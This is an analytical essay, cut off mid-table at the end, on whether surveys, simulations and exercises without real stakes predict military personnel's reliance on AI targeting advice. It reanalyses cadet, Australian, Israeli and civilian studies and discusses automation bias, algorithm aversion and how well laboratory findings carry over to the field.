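# Do studies without real stakes predict how soldiers will rely on AI in war?

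## What is measured, and what is missing when nobody can be hurt

Armed forces increasingly give their personnel decision-support systems, software that offers information, labels or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. The United States has used one such system, the Maven Smart System, to help select targets in its 2026 war against Iran. Officers there supposedly review every target before a strike order goes out, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The value of that review depends on how the officers treat the system's output, and above all on whether they catch its errors. Researchers have begun to measure this, but nearly always in surveys, simulations and exercises in which a wrong answer harms nobody. It is an open question whether people behave the same way in war.

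*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 survey of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They then usually saw a recommendation, attributed to an AI or to a human analyst, and could change their answer. A cadet who answered wrongly went on to the next picture. The course director offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course for completing the survey.

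In March 2003, the crew of a US Army Patriot missile battery saw a radar symbol indicating that a missile was coming directly at them. The object had not answered an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired and killed the two airmen in a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's computer used programmed criteria, an older kind of automation than today's AI, but the crew were in much the same position as soldiers using AI because they had to decide whether to act on a machine's label.

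The cadets had less time than the Patriot crew, who had a minute. Times under a minute have also been reported for real strikes. In a report excerpted by Longreads (2024), one source said the human check on targets from Lavender, an Israeli system, took about "20 seconds", though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. A survey can impose time pressure quite easily, but it cannot so easily reproduce the other conditions the Patriot crew faced.

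### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Reliance means acting on a machine's advice or output, and researchers score it from choices. Trust is the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal when one is uncertain and exposed to harm. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. (The words about exposure to harm matter to those who argue that a study without vulnerability cannot elicit trust in the first place.)

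Trust in a system and reliance on it can differ in either direction. People may have to rely on a system they think poorly of, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, or they may rate a system highly on a questionnaire and then override it the first time it surprises them. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link directly. They had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated cockpit tasks at once, any of which the aviators could hand over to automation. The aviators filled in one trust questionnaire before the session and another after each trial, while software logged how long they left the automation on. Neither questionnaire predicted the logged use. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, and leaving automation switched on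 is different from accepting a recommendation. Still, it would be unwise to treat a survey of soldiers' attitudes to AI as a measure of what they do with it.

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that it would be better to follow. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide automation bias into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong directions from the machine, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The Patriot crew made an error of commission.

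### Scoring a choice

Most experiments record the person's first answer, then the machine's advice, then the person's final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this sequence. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person whose final answer matches the advice followed the machine or already agreed with it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that the first answer lets researchers compare the final decisions with what the human or the machine would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two.

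Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the person follows or rejects it, which makes four outcomes. Kahn and colleagues call following right advice correct use and rejecting it algorithm aversion. They call following wrong advice automation bias and rejecting it a correct rejection.

Suppose soldiers classify 100 aircraft as friendly or enemy. Their first answers are right 75 times, and the machine is right 80 times.

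| Advice | First answer | Final answer | Trials | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Reliance cannot be inferred |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Correct use |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Algorithm aversion |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 9 | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Reliance cannot be inferred |

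In the first and last rows, the advice agreed with what the soldier had already said. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that such trials do not measure reliance.

There are six cases of automation bias, which is 6% of all 100 trials and 30% of the 20 trials with wrong advice. In five of those 20, the soldier was already wrong before the advice, so the advice could mislead the soldier in only the other 15, and the rate among those is 40%.

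The choice of denominator can also change which fault looks worse. The eight cases of algorithm aversion are 8% of all trials, 10% of the 80 trials with right advice, and 40% of the 20 trials in which right advice contradicted the first answer. The same behaviour therefore makes the soldiers look slightly more averse than biased with the first denominator, three times as biased as averse with the second, and equally averse and biased with the third.

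Each of these denominators is valid, but they measure different things. Dividing by all trials gives how often a person and a machine together produce this kind of error, so the result depends on both the person's habits and the machine's error rate. If the machine made half as many mistakes and the soldiers behaved exactly as before, the 6% would fall to about 3% and the 40% would not change. This matters for any comparison with war because the experimenter decides how often the advice is wrong. In the West Point experiment, chance determined whether each recommendation was correct, and no army would knowingly field a system like that. Kahn and colleagues appear to use two denominators in one paper. The rates in their table are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, while their regression includes only the trials in which that advice was wrong.

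Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who designed the original version of the aircraft task, mainly measure switching in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They count how often people changed their answer after receiving advice, whether the advice was good or bad. In the example, the person switched in 18 of 100 trials, and 12 of those switches were improvements. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses a "switch fraction", which divides the same 18 switches by the 35 trials that began in disagreement, giving 51%. A high switching rate is evidence of reliance, but it does not establish whether that reliance was excessive.

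Kahn and colleagues define "following" advice as switching to match it. Under that definition, a soldier who was right from the start and received correct advice has not followed it. Counting such trials as rejections would raise the number of cases of algorithm aversion in the example from eight to 68. To interpret any aversion figure, a reader needs to know how the researchers counted trials that began in agreement.

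A response can also meet the scoring definition of a bias without reflecting that bias. Suppose a machine is right nine times in ten, and the picture is so obscured that the soldier can only guess. The soldier would be sensible to follow the machine every time, but the scoring scheme would record automation bias whenever wrong advice contradicted the soldier's guess. For this reason, Kahn and colleagues count only the easier trials, in which cadets could check the answer against a guide. They also concede that a cadet who sticks to a first answer may be confident in it and have no particular feeling about algorithms, and that their design cannot detect errors of omission.

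Another problem, whichever denominator is used, is that the Patriot crew never gave a first answer, because the machine's label was on the screen before they had formed a view. The inquiry could establish that they acted on the label, but not what they would have said without it. Much military software also shows its output before the user has formed a view, so operational records will seldom contain the first answers needed for the measure experimenters prefer.

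### Three things a study may lack

Real stakes are the actual consequences of a choice: harm to others, danger to oneself, or being held to account. The Tornado case had all three.

Two men died. The cadets in the West Point survey knew that there was no real aircraft or crew, whatever story they had read.

The Patriot crew also believed the missile was coming for them, and they fired in self-defence. Such danger brings fear. Long operations also bring exhaustion, which is a condition people decide under rather than a consequence of the decision, but it tends to accompany danger. Laboratories often try to exclude exhaustion. Ranes and colleagues accepted only aviators with medical clearance to fly, ruled out alcohol for 24 hours and caffeine for 16 hours beforehand, and gave a two-minute seated rest between trials of about five minutes. These are good controls for a clean measurement, but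 they create conditions very different from those on the third night of an offensive.

The third element is accountability. Both the British and the Americans investigated the shooting-down. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline, but the crew could not have known that when they fired. Such inquiries can also take a long time. One British tank fired on another near Basra the same week, killing two soldiers. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, from the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, records that the military police investigation ran until May 2004 and that a board of inquiry convened only then. A decision-support system does not remove this burden, because US Army targeting doctrine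 keeps commanders as the final approval authority, as Global Security Review notes. An officer who expects an inquiry might be more willing to follow the machine's advice if doing so looks like a defence, or less willing if the officer expects to answer for the result alone.

These elements do not always occur together in war either. An officer who approves strikes from a distant headquarters makes decisions that affect other people's lives and may have to answer for them, but may be in little physical danger. A soldier deciding whether an approaching drone is hostile is in danger as well. So how closely a study resembles combat depends on which combat role it is compared with.

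The usual kinds of study supply the missing elements to different degrees. In a vignette study, participants read or view a short scenario and say how they would respond. In a screen simulation, they operate something like the real software. In a command-post exercise, headquarters staff work through a simulated operation without troops in combat. A live field exercise puts troops and equipment on real ground.

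| Setting | Harm to others from a wrong choice | Danger and exhaustion | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vignette | Described | None | Usually none |
| Screen simulation | Depicted | Time pressure and workload, no danger | Only if superiors see the results |
| Command-post exercise | Simulated | Tiredness if it runs for days, no danger | To superiors who observe |
| Live field exercise | Simulated, apart from accidents | Real exhaustion and some risk of accident, no enemy | To superiors, and to courts after a serious accident |

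The aircraft task falls between the first two rows because the story is invented but the cadets must actually tell wing shapes apart. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a paper on a more elaborate screen simulation. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Such a replica can come very close to the real screen, but its entry in the table's second column would still match a vignette's. Field exercises add considerable strain and supervision, but they aren't designed for a wrong identification to kill anyone.

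### Two ways for a result to carry over

Researchers who work with simulators judge a simulation by two standards. The first is absolute validity, which means that the simulation yields the same rates or values as the real setting. If soldiers in a simulation with absolute validity give in to wrong advice in 40% of the cases where it contradicts them, soldiers using the same system in combat should do so in about 40% of such cases.

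Relative validity is a weaker standard that requires the same ordering or direction of effects in simulation and combat, but not the same rates. If soldiers in a simulation follow a well-tested system more readily than an untested one, soldiers in combat should too, even if they follow both far more or far less often.

An army choosing between two screen designs needs only relative validity. It needs absolute validity to know how many of a machine's errors its officers will catch. A study could have neither if fear or exhaustion in combat erased or reversed the difference between the designs.

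## What experiments and exercises with military personnel have found

Three research teams have recently tested how military personnel use AI advice about targets, with differing results. American cadets seldom followed wrong advice. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence behind it came from a machine. Australian trainee officers seem to have almost entirely ignored the machine. In a fourth study, civilians deferred to a robot more than half the time when it disagreed with them. Nobody could be hurt in any of these studies, so real stakes can't explain why the results differ. Much of the difference comes from the tasks the researchers set and how they counted the answers.

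### Identifying an aircraft

The aircraft task used at West Point comes from Horowitz and Kahn, who gave it to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Their samples were representative, except in China and Russia, where they included only urban adults. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten scored rounds. They had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Enough of these features were visible in the five easier rounds to identify the aircraft, but in the harder rounds one feature could be hidden completely.

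People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that after AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. They interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident. But we can't tell from the switching rate alone whether these people relied on AI too much.

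Kahn and colleagues then gave the same task to West Point cadets. Of the 529 they invited, 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22, but 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues' model predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0–21.3%). These rates are about twice as high because the advice was wrong about half the time.

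Even the second pair includes trials in which the person's first answer was already wrong. This matters because the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. If the same accuracy held in the scored rounds, wrong advice contradicted about 200 of the cadets' correct first answers, and they changed 20 of them (10%). It contradicted about 410 of the civilians' correct first answers, and they changed 143 (35%). This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the published comparison understates the cadets' advantage.

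Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI probably accounts for some of this advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression gives the idea little support. Being a cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, but a person's background in AI, attitude to it and accuracy in practice did not. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways besides what they have learned about AI, starting with how the academy selects them. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does little harm because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is reasonable for the identification itself, but chatbots became widespread in those three years and could easily have changed how people treat advice from an AI.

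The cadets followed wrong advice half as often as the civilians, but their questionnaire answers gave little reason to expect this. Their average trust in AI was almost the same, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the civilians. The groups did differ on one item, which asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7.

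The result also may not extend far within the army. Horowitz said that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Sergeants and mid-career officers have not had the same courses, and Kahn and colleagues recommend testing them next. The cadets also had little in common with a junior officer at a radar screen beyond their age and some of their training. They worked alone on a 12-minute survey, for course credit that did not depend on correct answers.

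### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The cadets' figure almost certainly does not mean that these future officers rejected correct advice in nearly half of all cases, though an army would have good reason to worry if it did.

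The published table seems to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. The first evidence for this is that the table has 516 trials. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 such trials in total.

The advice was right in about half of these trials, or roughly 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. If they had counted only cadets who started with a wrong answer, received right advice and kept their answer, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 229 of the 258 trials, or 89%. But these were the easier rounds of a task that the same cadets got 77% right in practice. The count much more likely includes cadets who were right, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. By the same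 check, the civilians' first answers would have been wrong about 90% of the time, when pure guessing would make them wrong 50% of the time.

The true rate of aversion must be far lower. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, they started with a wrong answer in only about 60 of the trials where the advice was right. Even if they had kept their wrong answer in every one of those trials, the rate of aversion would be about 12% of all trials.

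This way of counting also explains why cadets and civilians scored almost the same. Only half the trials had correct advice, so the rate can't go much above 50%, and any group that seldom changes its answers will score close to that, however good its reasons for keeping them. The West Point survey is decent evidence about automation bias in cadets, but it provides hardly any evidence about algorithm aversion.

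### Deciding whether to fire

The Australian experiments came closer to the use of a weapon. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of tests at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. The 81 participants were trainee officers from the army, navy and air force, nearly all without combat experience. Each played a gunner who operated a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission.

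The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, an actor approached a member of the friendly party and produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, or let the clip run to its end. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial system that draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them. The other clips had no labels.

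The labels made no detectable difference among the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them and tested another 27 people. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still made no detectable difference.

| Picture | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 78.6% correct decisions | 78.2% | 75.9% |
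| Blurred | 69.4% correct decisions | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The researchers present these figures as belonging to the rifle-and-camera clips only. But they average out to the overall rates for both sets, so they must cover both.)

In the blurred clips, the trainees did best when the labels were wrong, which is surely chance. The trainees made only about 216 decisions with each kind of label in the clear clips and 108 in the blurred ones, so the difference between any two figures in the same row has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the clear clips and 12 for the blurred. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time. If wrong labels had misled the Australians equally often, this experiment could easily have failed to detect it, so the American and Australian findings may not conflict.

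The trainees nearly always shot the person with the rifle, but they usually shot the person with the camera too. For an actor in military clothing with incorrect labels, the researchers' model gives trainees a 94% chance of deciding correctly when the actor holds a rifle and a 32% chance when the actor holds a camera. The chance for the camera drops to 20% in the blurred clips. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute this to the camera's unusual shape.

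Elsewhere they conclude the opposite, that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They base this on the clear clips, where they report that trainees were correct 96% of the time when the right decision was to hold fire and 69% of the time when it was to shoot. These figures contradict the model. They would fit it if 96% of the decisions to hold fire were correct and 69% of the decisions to shoot were correct, which is probably what the researchers measured. On that reading, the trainees were too quick to shoot.

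These trainees needed the help that a correct label on the camera offered, so it is more striking that labels had so little influence. But the model estimates a single effect of labels across the rifle and camera clips, so labels may have helped somewhat with the camera.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss the same 81 trainees and suggest that some may have ignored the labels altogether because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the AI once they had noticed it make a mistake. Some felt no urgency because 20 seconds was plenty of time to look for themselves.

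The trainees' accounts of the labels were a poor guide to their decisions. After blurred clips with correct labels, 38% of responses said the labels had helped. After blurred clips with incorrect labels, 45% said the labels had done harm, but the trainees' decisions showed no such pattern of help and harm.

Unlike the West Point survey, this experiment showed the labels while the trainees were deciding, as the real equipment had for the Patriot crew. But the trainees gave no answers before seeing the labels, so the researchers could not tell which decisions a label had changed.

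In other ways the trainees' situation was very different from combat. The same actors kept reappearing, the enemy was obvious, and a session lasted about 20 minutes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend telling future participants more about the deadly consequences of a mistake, to see whether they then rely on the AI or use it to shift the blame. A better briefing might make people take the task more seriously, but they would still know they were watching actors.

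### Approving a strike

The Israeli study with the replica targeting system, *Black Box Warfare*, is the largest of the military studies. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. A University of Haifa page about the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, calls it an experimental survey and describes a plan to have personnel assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target.

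Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that these results come from a single study.

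According to a reader who commented on Schneier's post about the paper, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data behind each strike. The reader also reports that approval was higher among men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy. A blog comment is weak evidence, but decisions about strikes plausibly depend on much more than the quality of the advice.

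The paper describes its result as algorithmic aversion, but it is less clear that participants rejected advice they would have done better to follow. Whether an aircraft is friendly has a correct answer, but one officer may judge a strike that would kill a commander and several neighbours lawful while another judges it excessive, and there is no agreed answer to check them against. Participants who refused the strike were right to do so if the machine's case for it was weak.

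A preference for human intelligence also does not mean that people scrutinise the machine closely. If officers approved 95% of the strikes that human analysts proposed and 85% of those that an AI proposed, a researcher would correctly report that they were warier of the AI. Yet the officers might still be approving most of the AI's mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the officers approved.

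The study is evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. Shereshevsky points out that legal and ethical scholars often assume this without evidence. The second finding, that more detail closed the gap, is harder to interpret. According to the paper, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional strikes deserved approval.

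These participants and the screen they used were probably the closest to real war of any in this group of studies. But the finding is hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers approved targets from the Lavender system within seconds. Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

Other research asks officers what they think of AI without giving them any advice to follow. Paul Lushenko has run a conjoint experiment on trust in AI within the US military, in which respondents judged imaginary systems with varying features so that he could work out which features mattered to them. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work, together with a survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how far to use it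 and how closely to supervise it. That fits the cautious behaviour in the other studies quite well, but it is a finding about trust, which has been a weak guide to reliance.

### Why the findings differ

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) looks like the biggest outlier. In it, 558 civilians controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or allies, then had to remember which kind an unmarked image was. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other.

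| Study | Participants | Decision | Comparison | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Own first answer | Followed 8.3% of wrong AI advice (model estimate) |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | Clips with correct, incorrect or no labels | No detectable effect of labels |
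| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | Intelligence from human officers | Fewer approvals for AI |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Enemy or ally, from memory | Own first answer | Reversed 58% and 67% of decisions when the robot disagreed |

The 58% cannot be compared directly with the 9.0% for civilians in the aircraft task, because the two figures were calculated differently. Holbrook and colleagues divided by the cases in which the robot disagreed, and they counted every reversal, including those that happened to be right. The aircraft figure is a share of all easier trials with AI advice and counts only changes from right to wrong.

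The two can be put roughly on the same scale. The advice in the aircraft task was also random, so it must have contradicted people's first answers about half the time, however good those answers were. Across all nine countries, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If they hardly ever changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements, which is not so far from 58%.

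The same calculation for the cadets, who changed their answer in 14% of rounds, gives about 28%. (When Kahn and colleagues compare kinds of advice, they use rates of changed answers about half as large, 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, and it is unclear why.) The cadets yielded to advice less than civilians did, but far more than the 3.9% figure suggests.

Differences in how unsure people were probably explain some of the remaining gap. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on, while the cadets had a guide to the wing shapes and the Australians had a video of the person. Uncertain people also relied more on advice within Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. But harder pictures raised the rate by only about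 3.5 percentage points, so uncertainty is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Warnings are another possible explanation. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that an adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The Australian trainees were also warned, and they ignored the software's labels. But Holbrook and colleagues told their participants that the robot could be wrong, and this helped little. Perhaps a warning works mainly when people can see the errors for themselves. An Australian trainee could see that a phone had the wrong label and conclude that the software was unreliable, while Holbrook's participants had no way to tell when the robot was wrong.

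The machines were also unusually inaccurate, and not only in the aircraft task. The Australians saw wrong labels about as often as correct ones. Better systems may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has less reason to doubt the next one than a trainee who caught a mistake in the first few minutes. For this reason alone, the experiments may understate how often personnel would follow a wrong recommendation from a good system. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time.

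Training might explain why cadets did better than civilians, but no study in this group tested this by assigning some people to training and others to none. Training cannot explain much of the difference between the military studies, since the Australians were also trainee officers and almost half had taken a course in military ethics.

Finally, the Israeli participants had to decide whether to approve a strike rather than identify an aircraft. A person identifying an aircraft can err in either direction, and the advice may favour either answer, but a person approving a strike can accept everything the machine reports about the target and still refuse because too many civilians would die. Refusal is also the cautious choice, so general caution about killing will look like scepticism about the machine unless researchers compare responses to the machine with responses to a human source, as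 the Israeli team did. The same officer might therefore accept an AI's identification of a vehicle almost without thinking but balk at its proposal to bomb a house, which would be consistent with these studies.

### What exercises have recorded

Exercises come closer to war than surveys do, but the results that armed forces publish from them are mostly about something other than reliance.

The best-known results come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which tried out the Maven Smart System in exercises for several years before the war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a report by Emelia Probasco, write that units such as this one used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. With 20 people, the units performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

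These figures for speed and staffing are impressive, but they do not measure how carefully the 20 people checked each target. Maven gathers information that staff once had to request from several places and copy by hand. The team could have reached the same speed by saving time only on this work and checking targets as carefully as ever, or it may also have saved time by checking less. Even a high accuracy figure would not settle the matter, because a team that approved everything would be accurate whenever the software was.

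The US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which battle managers work with software that suggests courses of action, have a similar limitation. The results that the Air Force has publicised concern how quickly people and machines produce options, how many they produce and how many of those are workable. The share of workable options shows how often the software is wrong, but not how often a battle manager picks a bad option or rejects a good one.

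An exercise could measure this with little extra work. The organisers would need to plant a few wrong recommendations among the right ones and log which ones the staff approved. For some targets, they could ask a second team to decide without the software, to replace the first answers that experiments collect. This would be a fairer test than most of the experiments, because the organisers could make the software as reliable as the real system and let the staff get used to it before it made its first mistake.

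## Three views on whether the results carry over to war

Officers in an exercise with planted errors would still know that nobody would die if they missed one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think that studies without real stakes reveal little about war. Others think that comparisons carry over, such as which of two warnings makes people more careful, even if the percentages do not. A third group expects the percentages to be wrong in a predictable direction, but its members disagree about which one. Few of these researchers were writing about military AI, so many of the best arguments come from research on industrial automation, shooting and ordinary workplaces.

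### Why such studies might reveal little

One reason for scepticism is the meaning of trust. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automated systems, Lee and See (2004) define trust as requiring both uncertainty and vulnerability. They took the vulnerability requirement from research on trust between people, where the most widely used definition describes a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. On this account, people who hand a task to a machine are trusting it only if they risk something by doing so. Lee and See add that trust is not involved when people do not depend on the machine for any goal of their own.

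A West Point cadet looking at a partly hidden aircraft was uncertain but hardly vulnerable, because a wrong answer had no consequences. How often people follow an AI's recommendation under those conditions may have little to do with how often they would follow one when a life depends on it.

Sceptics can accept that the cadets didn't answer at random and still doubt that the results carry over to war. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance. If nothing is at risk, trust may play no part, but participants still have to click on something. They may follow the advice out of curiosity, or ignore it because they want to finish. Either way they produce a reliance score, and researchers can't tell from it whether the participants' choices came about in the same way as soldiers' choices in war.

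In *The missing consequences*, Biggs (2022) makes a related argument about experiments that test for racial bias by having people decide quickly whether to shoot a pictured person. Biggs, who works at the US Naval Special Warfare Command, points out that participants who shoot someone unarmed usually just see the next picture, and at most lose a few points. A police officer who does the same faces an investigation and perhaps a prosecution. Biggs adds that in a real encounter the other person can shoot back, so a slow decision can be as disastrous as a wrong one.

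How sure an officer should be before firing depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let W be the harm from shooting a friend and S the harm from failing to shoot an enemy in time. To minimize expected harm, the officer should fire if the chance that the target is hostile is greater than W / (W + S). In a survey, both mistakes are equally trivial, so the threshold is 50%. It drops to 20% if letting an enemy through is four times as bad as shooting a friend, and rises to 80% if shooting a friend is four times as bad.

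Suppose a machine labels an aircraft hostile, and the officer thinks the label is 70% likely to be right. The officer will fire in the survey, and also in a battle where letting an enemy through is the worse mistake, but will hold fire in a battle where shooting a friend is worse. The officer's opinion of the machine is the same in all three cases. The studies leave out the harm each mistake would do. One harm is a reason to fire and the other a reason to hold fire, and which is greater changes from one battle to the next. A sceptic can therefore say that the studies' estimates of reliance are uninformative, rather than just too high or too low.

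Recruiting soldiers instead of students doesn't solve the problem. Biggs thinks trained personnel know the difference between live fire and a simulation better than anyone, so they may be especially aware of what a simulation lacks.

I think this is a good argument against reading a survey percentage as a forecast, but it doesn't justify ignoring the studies. Lee and See do not draw the sceptical conclusion. They cite laboratory experiments, alongside observations of real workplaces, as evidence that researchers can measure trust consistently and that people tend to rely on the automation they trust. Vulnerability also comes in degrees, and a cadet who would be embarrassed to do badly is slightly vulnerable. Lee and See also name influences on reliance besides trust, including workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on. A laboratory can reproduce those without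 endangering anyone.

Biggs also accepts experiments, but he would rather run them in training where mistakes have consequences than try to make a laboratory look more like the field. He notes that some instructors have trainees fire non-lethal ammunition at each other, so that a slow or careless trainee feels pain and may inflict it. His objection therefore applies to most existing studies but not to every possible one. It also concerns people deciding alone whether to shoot, and does not establish that missing consequences distort how people treat a machine's advice.

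### Why comparisons might carry over

The classic defence of artificial experiments is *In Defense of External Invalidity*, by the psychologist Douglas Mook (1983). External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Mook argued that researchers often do not intend to generalise beyond that setting. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

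Some claims about military AI can be tested this way. The Israeli experiment counts against the claim that anyone who checks a machine's targets will end up approving them without scrutiny. The experiment does not have to resemble war closely, because the claim covers everyone who does such checks. Likewise, some cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft they could have checked against a guide, so lessons about AI do not make people immune to automation bias.

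Mook adds that an artificial setting can strengthen a generalisation. If people defer to a machine in a quiet room, with no enemy and no superior watching, the pressure of battle can't be the only cause of deference.

But an army usually wants more than proof that something can happen. It may want to know whether officers will check a system more carefully if they are told it is still in testing. To argue that a study's comparison of warned and unwarned groups carries over to war, one must also assume two things. The first is that the warning works the same way in both settings, for example by reminding people to look for errors. The second is that whatever is missing from the study would affect both groups about equally. If fear makes everyone more likely to follow the machine by about the same amount, it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's rate from the other's.

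Nobody has tested these premises for soldiers using AI in combat, but psychologists have checked how often laboratory comparisons hold up outside the laboratory. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) collected 38 pairs of results from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Each pair had one laboratory result and one field result on the same topic. The laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking, and they concluded that laboratories were doing quite well.

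Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71, but the correlation differed greatly between fields and between small and large effects.

| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Changed direction in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.71 | 14% (30 of 215) |
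| Industrial and organisational psychology | 0.89 | 2.8% (2 of 71) |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26.3% (21 of 80) |
| Small (up to 0.20) | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| Medium (0.20 to 0.40) | 0.56 | 6.1% |
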